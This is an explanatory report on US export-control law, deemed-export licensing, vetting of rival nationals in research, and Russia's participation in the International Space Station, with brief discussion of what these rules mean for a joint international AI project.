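# Export controls and the vetting of rival nationals in joint research, from the space station to AI

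## When sharing knowledge with a colleague counts as an export

United States export law covers knowledge as well as goods. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. For example, if an engineer in an American laboratory shows a controlled design to a Chinese colleague, the employer may need a government licence, much as it would to ship the finished device to China.

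The deemed-export rule is one of four American regimes that limit what people from rival countries may see and do in research. Arms export rules, another of the four, shaped Russia's part in the International Space Station. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment, a clause that Congress renews in its yearly spending laws, has barred NASA and the White House science office from bilateral work with China unless an exception applies. The Energy Department's national laboratories screen foreign visitors before letting them in. These rules were written with rockets, chips and nuclear weapons in mind, but they now also affect whether rival states could develop, test or oversee advanced AI together.

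### A research scientist in Massachusetts

Microwave Engineering Corporation, of North Andover, Massachusetts, makes antennas and other radio components for military and commercial customers. In 2009 it employed a Chinese research scientist on an H-1B visa, the usual US work visa for skilled foreigners. Between December 2009 and June 2010 the company's president, Rudolf Cheung, repeatedly gave the scientist controlled technical data on five research and manufacturing projects, according to the State Department charging letter quoted in Export Law Blog's *Delay in Filing Voluntary Disclosure Costs Company $100k* (2016). Greenberg Traurig's *Export Controls Action by the U.S. Department of State* notes that the company was then working under a government-approved security plan that barred all foreign persons from accessing such data.

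In *New ITAR Penalty for Unauthorized Technical Data Transfers*, the trade lawyer George W. Thompson describes how managers went ahead despite a compliance officer's warning that the scientist could not join these projects. The company later admitted that its staff had not understood what "foreign person" meant, or that the rules also covered data about a product still under preliminary evaluation. Thompson believes that if the company had applied for a licence, the State Department would have refused it because the scientist was a Chinese citizen.

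In June 2016 the company settled for $100,000. The offence was complete once the scientist had the antenna data, whether or not it ever reached China. In *Massachusetts Company Hit with ITAR Penalty for a Single Individual Deemed Export*, the law firm Steptoe described the case as unusual because it concerned one employee over six months, while such settlements typically follow wider failures. The firm emphasised that the company had taken almost two years to report what it found. Thompson thought the facts were commonplace and was a little surprised that the department had made them public.

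Other cases have ended in anything from a small settlement to prison. Cymer, a San Diego company, paid $19,250 in 2005 to settle five alleged violations, including the release of deep-ultraviolet light technology, used in making chips, to Russian and Chinese nationals, according to Mondaq's *Export Customs Trade Enforcement Highlights*. The Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison* reports that John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, got 48 months for illegally exporting technical data from an Air Force plasma research contract, in a case involving a Chinese citizen.

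### Two bodies of rules, and what a licence is

Cheung's company and Cymer broke different rules. The antenna data fell under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers. The ITAR cover defence articles, the technical data behind them, and defence services such as helping a foreign customer to build or repair them. Cymer's technology fell under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The EAR cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. They exclude anything that the State Department alone controls, so a company must first work out which department's list its product is on.

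Under both sets of rules, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident (a green card holder) or a protected individual such as a refugee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines a "release" of controlled technology to include any look at an item that reveals the technology and any spoken or written exchange of it. A workshop tour or a conversation at a whiteboard can therefore qualify.

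These limits do not affect most research. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*, a guide for its own staff, stresses that hiring a foreigner does not in itself create a deemed export; the question arises only if that person will receive controlled information. Much university work also falls largely outside export licensing because it counts as fundamental research, whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly. Whether an item under the EAR needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going and sometimes who will use it.

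A licence permits the release of a described technology to a named recipient, for a stated purpose and under conditions. To get one for a foreign engineer, an employer sends the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the engineer's résumé and a letter explaining the job and the technology. Under the standard conditions in BIS's guidance for applicants, the employer may release only the minimum the job requires, the licence lasts at most two years, and the engineer must certify in writing that he or she understands the terms. Under the arms rules, the State Department can approve a technical assistance agreement, which lets a US company share ITAR-controlled data or services with named foreign parties. Much of the cooperation on the space station depended on such approvals.

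The Bureau of Industry and Security handled about 30,500 licence applications of all kinds in 2025, and its *Annual Report to Congress* puts the average wait at 62 days. Until the bureau decides, the employer has to keep the engineer away from the controlled work. In a US-China Business Council survey, *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 35% of companies cited delays in deemed-export licences. The council represents firms that trade with China and want faster approvals, so its figure is better evidence that the delays irritate companies than that they harm them.

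### Information, entry, money and employment

The phrase "bans on Chinese scientists" can refer to several kinds of restriction. A government can restrict what a person may learn, where the person may go, what public money may pay for, or whom an institution may employ. An arrangement that complies with one restriction can still violate another.

The deemed-export rule and the ITAR both restrict information, so in principle a foreign engineer can work at a company as long as the controlled material stays out of reach. Companies manage this with a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may see what and is backed by locks, passwords, training and checks on staff. Unlike the EAR, the ITAR also cover services, so an American who helps a foreign client with a weapon system may need approval for the help itself.

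Screening at the national laboratories mainly controls entry. Before a foreign national enters a site or logs on to a laboratory computer, officials may run an indices check, a search of US government records for information on that person. They decide whether to grant access to the site based partly on what the visitor would see.

The Wolf Amendment forbids the two agencies to spend their funds on bilateral dealings with China, whatever the subject. Two astronomers could discuss published data on distant galaxies without an export licence, but the same discussion could still be prohibited if NASA paid for it as part of a joint programme with a Chinese institute. The exemption for open research is therefore of little help to NASA in its dealings with China.

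Outright bars on employment are the bluntest of the four restrictions. New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026) reports that in January 2026 eleven US senators urged the Energy Secretary to bar Chinese citizens from working in the national laboratories. The other restrictions can have nearly the same effect, because a laboratory that expects a long wait for a licence, or a refusal, may hire someone else.

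### The passport and the person

Each of these restrictions can depend on a person's nationality alone or on a check of the individual. An individual check covers where the person has worked, whom she stays in touch with, who pays her, and whether anything suggests she would pass on a secret.

The ITAR rely heavily on nationality, and the State Department has a standing policy of denying licences for certain countries. The list reproduced in Caltech's *DDTC Country Policies and Embargoes* includes China and Russia. The EAR and the ITAR also define nationality differently. Under the EAR, a release counts as an export to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that under the ITAR, it counts as an export to every country where the recipient holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency. The Commerce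 Department therefore treats an engineer who grew up in China and later became a Canadian citizen as Canadian, while the State Department treats her as both Chinese and Canadian. If she then gets an American green card, she stops being a foreign person under both sets of rules, even though her family, friends and bank accounts have not moved.

Decisions on deemed-export licences under the EAR combine the two methods in a fixed order. BIS first considers whether its policy would allow the technology to go to the applicant's home country. If not, it refuses the licence, however good the applicant's record. If so, it examines the applicant's résumé for evidence about the risk of diversion, meaning that the technology ends up with unauthorised users, and may refuse the licence on that basis.

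Both sets of rules rely more on individual checks when the employer is foreign. Suppose a company in Germany has permission to hold controlled American technology and wants to share it with a regular employee from a third country. Under the EAR, the company can often do so without a further licence if, among other conditions, it screens the employee for "substantive contacts" with a group of countries under US arms embargoes, including China. Under the regulation, nationality does not in itself prohibit access. The ITAR contain a similar provision, and Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (July 2026) lists what such screening covers: regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, lasting business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion.

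The same article argues that American AI companies should adopt this approach, with light checks for most staff and thorough ones for the few who could copy a model or switch off its safeguards. But the senators who wrote to the Energy Secretary argue that vetting cannot be enough, because China's security laws oblige its citizens to assist the intelligence services and Beijing pressures its citizens abroad.

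The two sides disagree about how much a clean record predicts. If most leaks come from people with traceable ties to a foreign government, a competent check should catch many of those people, and a blanket ban excludes many talented researchers for little gain. But a clean record is much weaker evidence if a state can coerce almost anyone into leaking by threatening a parent back home, and nationality, though crude, then starts to look useful. Individual checks also have a practical weakness, because it is hard for an investigator to share suspicions with an employer who may be legally required to show them to the employee. California's law on background reports creates this difficulty for the AI companies based there.

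### Why this matters for a joint AI project

A joint AI project is a proposed body in which several states, including rivals, would develop, test or oversee advanced AI together. Part of its appeal is that it could make their promises to each other believable. Suppose the United States and China each promise not to train an AI system beyond an agreed level of ability. Neither can easily check on the other from outside, because a data centre running a forbidden training run looks much like any other busy data centre, and each has a reason to cheat if it expects the other to. If Chinese engineers worked inside the American facility and American engineers inside the Chinese one, each government would have people who could notice and report a breach, which would make breaking the promise riskier.

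Vetting regimes exist to keep those same people out.

Individual checks don't remove this conflict, and in one respect they make it worse. A joint project needs a witness whom the rival government trusts and hears from regularly, but the screening treats regular contact with that government as a warning sign. A Chinese-born engineer with no continuing ties to Beijing will pass a check for substantive contacts, which suits an American employer, but that engineer cannot reassure the Chinese government.

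The severity of the conflict depends on what the witness has to see. A witness might be able to confirm that a data centre is doing only the agreed work by inspecting its logs and machines, without access to the model weights, the learned numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run a trained AI model. But outsiders may be unable to vouch for a training run without understanding it well enough to repeat it. In that case, a Chinese engineer's ordinary working day would involve one deemed export after another.

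Just Security reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to two of its newest models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone, including its own foreign employees. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June.

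American rules have made exceptions for a rival before, though. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited exports, imports, and sales to or from certain countries* (2022) sets out a policy of denying arms licences for listed countries and removes most of the usual exemptions for them. The same paragraph as the ban keeps an exemption for exports to Russia that support government cooperation in space.

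## The rule on foreign nationals and the exemption for open research, 1985 onward

The exemption for open research is older than the written rule on foreign nationals that it limits. In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, a short order on federally funded research at universities and laboratories. His administration was worried about Soviet-bloc spying on American science. In 1982 the government had sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study, led by Dale Corson of Cornell University, of how much technology was leaking and how. According to the directive, the study found a significant flow to the Soviet Union, but little of it came through universities and open scientific exchange.

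Reagan told federal agencies to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. If an agency thought national security required control of a project, it was to classify the work. It was to consider classification before awarding the grant, so a professor would know from the start whether she could talk about her results.

*Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, in *Physics Today*, called the directive a milestone. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole. The directive allows restrictions that come from "applicable U.S. Statutes", which include the export-control laws. The Commerce Department has held to that reading. When a commenter on its 2015 draft rules argued that classification was the only way the government could restrict research it funded, the department replied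 that this was incorrect and that it could control unclassified technology too (*Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, Federal Register, 2016).

### From intent to nationality

Before 1994 the Commerce regulations counted a release of technical data inside the United States as an export if the person releasing it knew or intended that the data would go abroad. On 22 March 1994 the Bureau of Export Administration, the forerunner of BIS, dropped that condition. Its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1994) made any release to a foreign national an export to that person's home country, but exempted permanent residents and protected individuals. The bureau put the rule into force the same day without asking for public comment because it believed it was writing down a long-standing interpretation and imposing no new control.

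The department's inspector general later tried to find out how the change had come about. A former lawyer at the bureau said that industry had asked for clearer language, but the bureau had very little on file, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004). Whatever the earlier practice, the old wording had let an employer argue that its Chinese engineer had no plans to take the data home. Under the new wording, her plans no longer affected whether the rule applied, though they could still affect whether she got a licence.

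The Bureau of Industry and Security defends the rule in its *"Deemed Export" FAQs* by arguing that nothing passes on design know-how more effectively than working side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee, which the Commerce Secretary appointed to review the rule, found in *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007) that the United States was the only member of the main international export-control groups to license deemed exports, and that its allies relied mostly on visa checks and intelligence. Congress and the executive can therefore change the rule without negotiating with other governments.

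### The test in six questions

Most of the current wording comes from a revision that took effect on 1 September 2016. An employer or university has to work through six questions before it shares technology with a foreign person.

1. **Is the technology subject to the EAR?** Nearly all technology in the United States is, unless another department controls it. The main exclusions cover published material, the contents of patents, what universities teach in catalogue courses, and fundamental research.
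2. **Is it public, or on its way to being public?** Technology counts as published once anyone may obtain it and pass it on, and a free posting on the internet is enough. Fundamental research qualifies if the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions.
3. **How does the Commerce Control List classify it?** The list gives each entry a code. The know-how for making advanced chips, for example, comes under 3E001. Technology that is subject to the EAR but has no entry of its own falls into a residual class, EAR99, and seldom needs a licence.
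4. **What is the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency?**
5. **Would sending this technology to that country require a licence?**
6. **Does a licence exception apply?** Some exceptions come with their own vetting. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Computer Technology and Software Eligible for Export Under License Exception* (2004), the bureau widened the exceptions for certain computer technology and introduced a "foreign national review".

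The employer needs a licence only if the answer to the fifth question is yes and no exception applies.

The 2016 revision changed the second question more than the others. BIS added mathematics to the fields that can count as fundamental research. It also agreed to exempt software, after 32 commenters objected to a draft that mentioned only technology. Some pointed out that scientists may write up a finding in computer code as well as in English. BIS refused to exempt physical goods, so a laboratory can publish its work on a dangerous bacterium without a licence but may still need one to send a sample to a partner abroad.

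On the fourth question, four commenters raised problems with the deemed-export wording, in particular how hard it is to establish whether someone is a permanent resident of a foreign country. BIS conceded that they had a point but thought the matter too complicated to settle in that rule.

### A Chinese and a German researcher

Suppose an American chip company hires two researchers on work visas, one Chinese and one German, to improve a manufacturing process. Both cases start with the same facts. The company keeps the process secret, so the exemptions for published and fundamental research don't apply, and the know-how is on the control list only for national security reasons.

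The Chinese researcher's employer needs a licence. An exception for technology that the government controls solely on national security grounds does not extend to China. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves the application, it attaches conditions that can shape the job. The standard conditions for chip technology, set out in BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*, cap what she may receive at the 65-nanometre generation, now long out of date, and bar her from technology for building the lithography machines that print circuits. They also forbid access to "neutral network technology", presumably a misprint for "neural".

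The control list may also require a licence for the German researcher, but the same exception will ordinarily let him start work without one. A German passport doesn't guarantee this. *Export Controls* (2002), a review by Congress's audit office (GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office), reports that Commerce approved licences for some Germans in fiscal year 2001.

If the Chinese researcher had become a permanent resident of Germany, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would treat her as German. By the same logic, a German whose latest permanent residency was in China would count as Chinese. If someone's status is uncertain, for instance because of a possible link to a missile programme, BIS weighs their family, professional, financial and employment ties to decide which nationality to apply.

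At a university that intends to publish everything, neither researcher needs a licence for what the project discovers. But if the chip company sends the university its secret process as a starting point, that process remains controlled, and the Chinese researcher may not see it without a licence. BIS made this explicit in 2016, despite complaints from universities that it was narrowing Reagan's directive.

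### Running a machine and learning to build one

A foreign scientist may operate a controlled machine every day without receiving controlled technology. The control list covers the technology needed for the "development", "production" or "use" of a listed item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing, and it interprets this to mean that information counts as "use" technology only if it covers all six. The bureau's *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items* applies this to a fermenter, a vessel for growing microbes. A researcher typically operates and maintains the fermenter and perhaps repairs it, which is fewer than the six activities required. Entering a high-containment laboratory does not trigger the rule either.

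The reasoning is that an operator who returns home knows which settings to choose, while someone who has seen the design data could help build another machine. BIS's matching rule of thumb is that information probably belongs in the residual class if it would not help anyone improve the design or copy the item.

The inspector general thought this reading made the control on "use" nearly worthless, because hardly anyone performs all six tasks and so hardly anyone would need a licence. At two of the nine universities they visited, the inspectors found fermenters of 250 and 300 litres that were generally open to any student or employee, although the control list covers fermenters of 20 litres or more. The Defense Department's licensing office read the list of six tasks as "and/or". The advisory committee later added that two people acting together could each learn three of the tasks and between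 them know all six, without either needing a licence.

The critics had the stronger argument about the wording. But changing "and" to "or" would have imposed a large practical burden, since a laboratory might then have needed a licence before showing a foreign student how to run its equipment. COGR, an association of research universities, wrote in its *Summary of University Concerns with Commerce IG Report* (2004) that the inspector general's recommendations caused the universities "grave concern". BIS put the change out for comment in March 2005, received 311 responses, and withdrew it in May 2006. Even the advisory committee, which found the "and" illogical, advised keeping it unless the government replaced the whole system, since people at least understood it.

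On the Commerce Department's advice, the National Institutes of Health applied for 37 deemed-export licences. Commerce spent 17 months processing them, then told the institutes that they no longer needed to apply, though the definition of "use" had not changed. GAO's *Export Controls* (2011) cites the episode as evidence that Commerce officials were themselves unsure what the term meant.

### When a sponsor can hold back the results

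Publication matters because there is little point in hiding results from a Chinese student in the laboratory if anyone in Beijing will be able to read them in the paper. But if a sponsor can keep some of the findings out of print, the student may learn something that never becomes public.

BIS therefore looks at the research contract. If a company may review the findings to decide what is published, the work is proprietary, and a foreign researcher working on controlled technology needs a licence. The same applies if a government sponsor restricts publication. The work stays exempt if a sponsor checks a draft solely to make sure that it does not accidentally reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. It also stays exempt if publication is delayed. In 2015 BIS proposed that research must be free to appear without delay, but it dropped the phrase after a commenter observed that papers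 run late for many reasons. The researchers only have to intend to publish, so a journal's rejection does not put anyone in breach.

An institution can accidentally lose the exemption by being cautious. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory with many foreign guests, considered most of its work fundamental research, but it had also set up an editorial board to clear all its publications for sensitive material. The inspector general pointed out that this review might disqualify the institute. When asked, BIS said it needed to know more about the board before deciding.

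The obvious weakness is that anyone can claim an intention to publish and later drop it. The inspector general imagined a Chinese graduate student working with an American on the dengue virus. They need no licence as long as the American intends to publish, but he can change his mind after the student has learned the results. The advisory committee complained that the definition was circular, because nobody had settled what is "ordinarily published" or who decides. These are fair criticisms of the drafting but weaker evidence of harm, since the dengue case was hypothetical and Corson's study had found open university science to be a minor channel even for the Soviet Union. The 2016 revision kept intent to publish as the test.

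### How the arms rules differ

*University Research Under Siege* (Lessard-Templin, 2009) explains that an employer has much less to work out under the ITAR, because every destination needs approval. The German researcher's employer must therefore apply too, and has a reasonable chance of approval, but the Chinese researcher's employer faces the State Department's standing policy of denial.

The State Department has also become stricter about nationality. In 2004, according to the inspector general, it counted only the nationalities a person currently held, whereas it now also counts those given up. Commerce considered becoming stricter too, after the inspector general urged it to require a licence for anyone born in a country to which the technology could not freely go, whatever the person's current passport. It dropped the proposal in May 2006, together with the change to "use". Commerce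 decided that the citizenship or residency a person had chosen was a better indicator of affiliation than place of birth.

Universities learned how strict the arms rules are from the case of John Reece Roth, a Tennessee plasma researcher who went to prison. Roth's project had an American and a Chinese research assistant, and at first he gave them separate work. When the problems proved hard, he let them share information. Lessard-Templin, who used the case to argue for looser controls, notes that Roth already held a patent on the technology behind the research. The patent did not protect him, because the project produced unpublished data for an Air Force weapon programme.

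Only an employer abroad can clear its own staff by screening them for substantive contacts. BIS first published its version of this provision as guidance in October 2013 and wrote it into the EAR in the 2016 revision. If a company in Munich clears a Chinese engineer this way and she then takes a job in Boston, her new employer can't rely on its own screening. It has to apply for a licence, and it should expect a refusal if the technology falls under the ITAR.

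### Few applications and hardly any refusals

Commerce has approved most deemed-export applications for dual-use technology. GAO's 2002 review, which used the department's licensing database, found that it approved 822 applications and rejected three in fiscal year 2001. Chinese nationals accounted for 73% of the approvals. Even if all three rejections involved Chinese nationals, Commerce approved about 200 Chinese cases for each one it rejected. The advisory committee's figures for the following years show the same pattern.

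| Fiscal year | Applications | Approved | Refused | Processing days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 706 | 84% | 4 | 87 |
| 2003 | 846 | 92% | 9 | 62 |
| 2004 | 995 | 87% | 6 | 42 |
| 2005 | 707 | 89% | 4 | 40 |
| 2006 | 865 | 87% | 1 | 40 |
| 2007 | 1,056 | 85% | under 1% | 40 |

Commerce returned most of the remaining applications without a decision, because they were incomplete or the applicant did not need a licence. The day counts exclude time a case spent on hold.

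These figures date from before the United States tightened its controls on chips for China, so they are a poor guide to a Chinese applicant's chances now. They show that a licensing system based on nationality can still approve people of the nationality that most concerns officials. Commerce's approvals for Iranian and Iraqi nationals are more striking, because the general policy was to refuse exports to those countries. Between fiscal years 2000 and 2003 it approved 78 of 107 such applications, relying on a 1997 legal opinion that the export bans did not apply to Iranian and Iraqi citizens in the United States. The inspector general asked Commerce to reconsider, noting that the whole rule rests on treating a release of technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country.

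A high approval rate could mean that the checks work and the applicants are harmless, or that the checks find little. In 2004 Commerce sent every application to the FBI for a name check, which produced some adverse results. The CIA had stopped reviewing individual applicants in October 2001 because it rarely found anything. Instead, it sent Commerce a monthly disc of reports to search, and officials said they had never had a match. The inspector general wanted to examine 111 licences more closely but could not fully do so, because a computer system fault kept BIS from producing the résumés and the results of the checks.

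Defense Department officials told GAO in 2002 that they would not have accepted many licence applications without the conditions attached to them. But Commerce did not regularly visit companies to check that they met those conditions. Its officials admitted that staff lacked the expertise to tell whether a foreign engineer had helped to design a chip above the permitted level, and that nobody could monitor what colleagues said to each other. Commerce started a monitoring programme in fiscal year 2006 and dropped it after 2007, citing its budget and other priorities.

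### The employers who never applied

The reviewers worried more about employers that submitted no applications. Four companies accounted for more than 60% of applications in fiscal year 2003. The inspector general's staff interviewed officials at nine leading universities, three technology companies and two defence contractors, and learned that most of the universities and federal research agencies had never considered that the know-how accompanying a controlled machine might need a licence.

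In a 2011 review, GAO compared work visas with technology licenses for people from 13 countries of concern. Between fiscal years 2004 and 2009, the immigration service approved about 1.05 million specialist work visas in engineering, computing and the sciences, while Commerce licensed releases of technology to 3,178 people, or roughly one for every 330 visas. Commerce had also cut back its search for missing license applications. It screened about 54,000 overseas visa applications in fiscal year 2001 and 150 in 2009, because it had decided to rely on leads and intelligence instead.

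GAO acknowledged that many visa holders fell outside the rule, so one in 330 is not a rate of violation. A programmer who writes payroll software, for example, needs a visa but no export licence. GAO recommended that Commerce find out how many visa holders should have had licences, and Commerce agreed. The penalties are firmer evidence of violations, though they probably capture only part of the problem. In those six years Commerce fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million for releasing technology to foreign nationals. Nine of the 16 investigations that ended in penalties involved people from a single country, which GAO did not name publicly.

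The advisory committee concluded that the government was guarding too much, and that better enforcement of the existing rule would not fix this. It found that rivals could get most of the listed technology elsewhere, and that American laboratories would barely function without foreign scientists. Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin, chaired the committee. Its members came mostly from universities and industry, and included two former senior CIA officials. They held six meetings and heard 45 presentations.

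The committee proposed to build "high walls" around a few technologies with serious military uses and to leave most of the rest alone. An official would first consider where the applicant was born, where she had lived, what she had done and where her loyalties probably lay. The official would refuse the application if this review raised a serious concern, and in nearly all cases if the information was classified or had significant military value. Otherwise, the presumption would be in the applicant's favour. She would need no licence if the knowledge was readily available abroad or if the work was fundamental research. An employer with a good record could qualify as a "trusted entity" and make the decision itself, subject to annual audits.

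This would have made the rule stricter for some people and more lenient for most. It would have distinguished a UK citizen who had left Iran as a baby from one who had left last year, which the existing test does not do. It would also have required officials to judge loyalty, which is much harder than checking a passport. The 2016 revision kept the passport test.

### Hiring only citizens to be safe

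The deemed-export rule does not require employers to hire only US citizens, and another law often forbids it. The rule takes its definition of protected individuals from 8 U.S.C. 1324b, a section of immigration law that exists mainly to stop employers from discriminating over citizenship. The definition covers US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents, and export law treats all of them like citizens. A company that advertises only for citizens to avoid licensing turns away people who would never have needed a licence, and it may be breaking the law. It can insist on citizenship if a statute, regulation or government contract requires it, but the EAR do not.

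The law on citizenship discrimination does not cover people on temporary work visas, so a company may prefer a green card holder to a Chinese engineer on such a visa whose export licence could take months. The company cannot legally reject everyone of Chinese origin, because that would also exclude American citizens, and civil rights law forbids hiring decisions based on national origin.

BIS asks for the place of birth and all citizenships of anyone for whom a company seeks a licence, and employers are wary of putting those questions to job applicants. When companies raised this, the bureau answered that the details normally came from résumés and background checks, and that the EAR do not regulate employment. An employer can make the questions less risky by choosing its candidate before asking about export status, but the licence conditions may then keep that person away from much of the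 project they were chosen to lead.

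## Russia in the International Space Station under United States arms export rules, 1993 onward

The State Department has a standing policy of refusing arms export licences for Russia, yet Americans and Russians have lived together on the International Space Station since November 2000. Each country's engineers need to know a good deal about the other's hardware to keep the crew alive, and some of that hardware is closely related to missiles. To manage this, the partners agreed in writing on what they would share, and Congress and the State Department made exceptions as needed.

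### A bargain over missiles

In January 1984 President Reagan ordered NASA to build a space station and invited America's friends and allies to take part. Canada, Japan and a group of European countries joined under a 1988 agreement. On 6 December 1993 the United States and these partners invited Russia, which accepted eleven days later. Their official reason was that Russia had more experience of long missions than any of them, above all on its Mir station.

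Washington also wanted Russia to stop selling missile technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Extending NASA's Exemption from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act* (2008) describes how this aim was linked to Russia's participation in the station. On 2 September 1993 Vice President Al Gore announced that Russia would join the station and abide by the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of guidelines that supplier countries follow to limit the spread of ballistic missiles. The United States agreed to pay Russia $400 million for its cooperation. NASA's payments for station-related work between 1994 and 1998 came to about twice that.

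The Office of Technology Assessment (1995), which advised Congress on science, described what Americans hoped for and feared from Russia's involvement. NASA's orders would give work to Russian engineers who might otherwise build missiles abroad. But the Russian modules were on the station's "critical path", so any delay to them would delay everything that depended on them. Observers doubted that the Russian space industry would survive, and worried about the condition of its launch site at Baikonur. They also feared that a crisis inside Russia, or a conflict between Russia and another country, would lead one side to withdraw. Some Americans disliked paying an industry that had helped to arm the Soviet Union. The decision to include Russia also strained relations with Europe, Japan and Canada, which had already put up with years of American redesigns and rising costs.

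Russia badly needed the money, but it was relying on American payments that Congress could stop, and did in 2000. According to GAO's *Space Station* (1999), by April 1999 NASA had to keep planning for the possibility that Russia would not deliver.

The Office of Technology Assessment recommended as much frank communication as possible to avoid surprises, and even "interpenetration" of the two programmes, but American export law worked against this.

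### What Article 19 requires

The partners set out their compromise in an intergovernmental agreement of 1998, which the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reproduces. Much of the agreement keeps the partners' work separate. Each partner designs, builds and runs its own modules, and keeps legal jurisdiction over them and over its own nationals on board. Article 19, which has eight paragraphs, covers what the partners have to tell each other.

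1. Each partner must transfer the technical data and goods that its space agency needs to transfer to meet its responsibilities, provided that both sides consider the transfer necessary. It must handle requests quickly. No partner has to break its own laws.
2. Exchanges between companies fall outside this duty. Governments promise their best efforts to process them quickly, but national law governs them.
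3. Data needed for interfaces, integration and safety normally pass without restriction. The sender can mark other data as export-controlled, proprietary or classified. A mark for export control can limit the data to station work and forbid the recipient to share them beyond its own contractors without written permission. Classified material moves only if both sides agree.
4. The recipient must respect the markings and write them into its contracts. It must protect classified material at least as well as the sender does.
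5. The recipient gains no rights beyond those conditions.
6. A partner that leaves must go on protecting what it has received, unless the withdrawal terms provide otherwise.
7. Anything sent to the European Space Agency counts as sent to all the European partner states and the agency's designated contractors, unless the sender specifies otherwise.
8. The space agencies will write guidelines on information security.

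To connect an American module to a Russian one, NASA's engineers need interface and safety data: the dimensions of the port, the voltage of the power supply, the air pressure, and what could burn or leak. They do not need the drawings a Russian factory uses to make its pumps, and Russia does not need the American equivalent. The deemed-export rule makes a similar distinction between running a machine and learning to build one.

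The duty to share extends to manufacturing data when safety depends on workmanship. If NASA's engineers cannot tell whether a Russian tank will crack without knowing how the factory welded it, Russia must share the welding data, though it may mark them and limit their use. Article 19 therefore gives detailed design and manufacturing data no blanket protection, and the duty to share them always depends on whether the other side needs them.

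Two provisions in the first paragraph weaken the duty considerably. Both sides must consider a transfer necessary, so the owner of the data can block it by disagreeing. National law also comes first, so the State Department could withhold anything the United States had promised Russia. Article 19 does not provide for inspections, so the sender has to trust the recipient to respect a marking. The agreement did establish that requests between the space agencies were normal business, and it gave them a way to send sensitive material with conditions attached.

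### Sending a part to Moscow

In the mid-1990s NASA gave its staff a procedure for exporting any item or file to Russia. They had to find an international agreement or contract that covered it, work out whether the State or Commerce Department controlled it, and then obtain a licence or identify an exemption. Controlled items needed a label warning that it was illegal to divert them to another country or use them for anything NASA had not intended. The shipping list had to be in English and Russian, and the recipient had to have copies two weeks ahead. Staff could carry an item by hand only in an emergency, because Russian customs tended to delay such items or place them under "arrest".

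In November 1999 GAO reported on NASA's exports for the station, after members of Congress had raised concerns about the safeguards. Since April 1995 the Commerce Department had issued nine licences for specific items and one special licence that let NASA send preapproved items without applying each time. NASA had used the special licence only once, because it had gone out of date and getting a new individual licence was easier than updating it. The State Department had issued NASA no licences for the station.

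NASA made at least one shipment without the export license it required. In January 1997 it sent Russia radiation-hardened optical couplers, which use light to pass signals between circuits. Hardening helps electronics survive in orbit, and it is also useful in weapons that must work during a nuclear war. Aviation Week's *NASA illegally exported technology for Space Station, GAO reports* attributes the mistake to NASA's reliance on a statement from the manufacturer.

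GAO's summary describes one mistaken export, which does not establish a pattern of leaks. But NASA's own reviews might have missed such a pattern, because its audit reports for 1997 and 1998 were little more than completed checklists. In December 1999 NASA sent its export administrators new guidance on who should carry out the audits and what they should examine, according to GAO. Among its partners, NASA expected to export encryption technology, which protects the commands sent to the station, only to Japan and Europe.

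### A conversation between two companies

Article 19 leaves companies to national law, and by 2007 contractors made up most of the workforce that ran the station for NASA. The International Space Station Independent Safety Task Force (IISTF), which carried out a safety review that Congress had ordered in 2005, described how American controls divided the programme. The station's own hardware came under the Commerce Department's rules, the EAR, while the new vehicles that would carry supplies to it came under the ITAR. Each American contractor had to apply for a separate technical assistance agreement for each relationship with the European, Japanese or Russian space agencies.

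Suppose an American company that helps run mission control in Houston wants to consult a Russian company about a new European cargo ship. The ship will dock with the Russian part of the station, and the Americans want to know what the crew should do if the ship approaches too fast.

The American company first drafts an agreement that names the Russian company and describes the data and the purpose. The government offers no standard form, and companies often assume the worst and write restrictive terms. Officials at the State and Defense Departments review the draft, and State may approve it with conditions. For example, it might let the Americans describe how the ship will behave after a sensor fails, but not how the software detects the failure. The Russian company must also sign the agreement, accepting American limits on what it does with the information, before the engineers can talk.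 If the Russians need help from a supplier that the agreement doesn't name, the Americans must apply to amend it, which can take months.

Andre Farand, the European Space Agency's export-control specialist, told SpaceNews in 2007 that ten companies would write ten different agreements. Some agreements covered only Germany, Italy or the Netherlands. If the agency had signed them as written, its station staff could not have discussed the material with their headquarters in Paris or with a Spanish colleague. Some of the agency's contractors had signed agreements that stopped them from talking to the agency.

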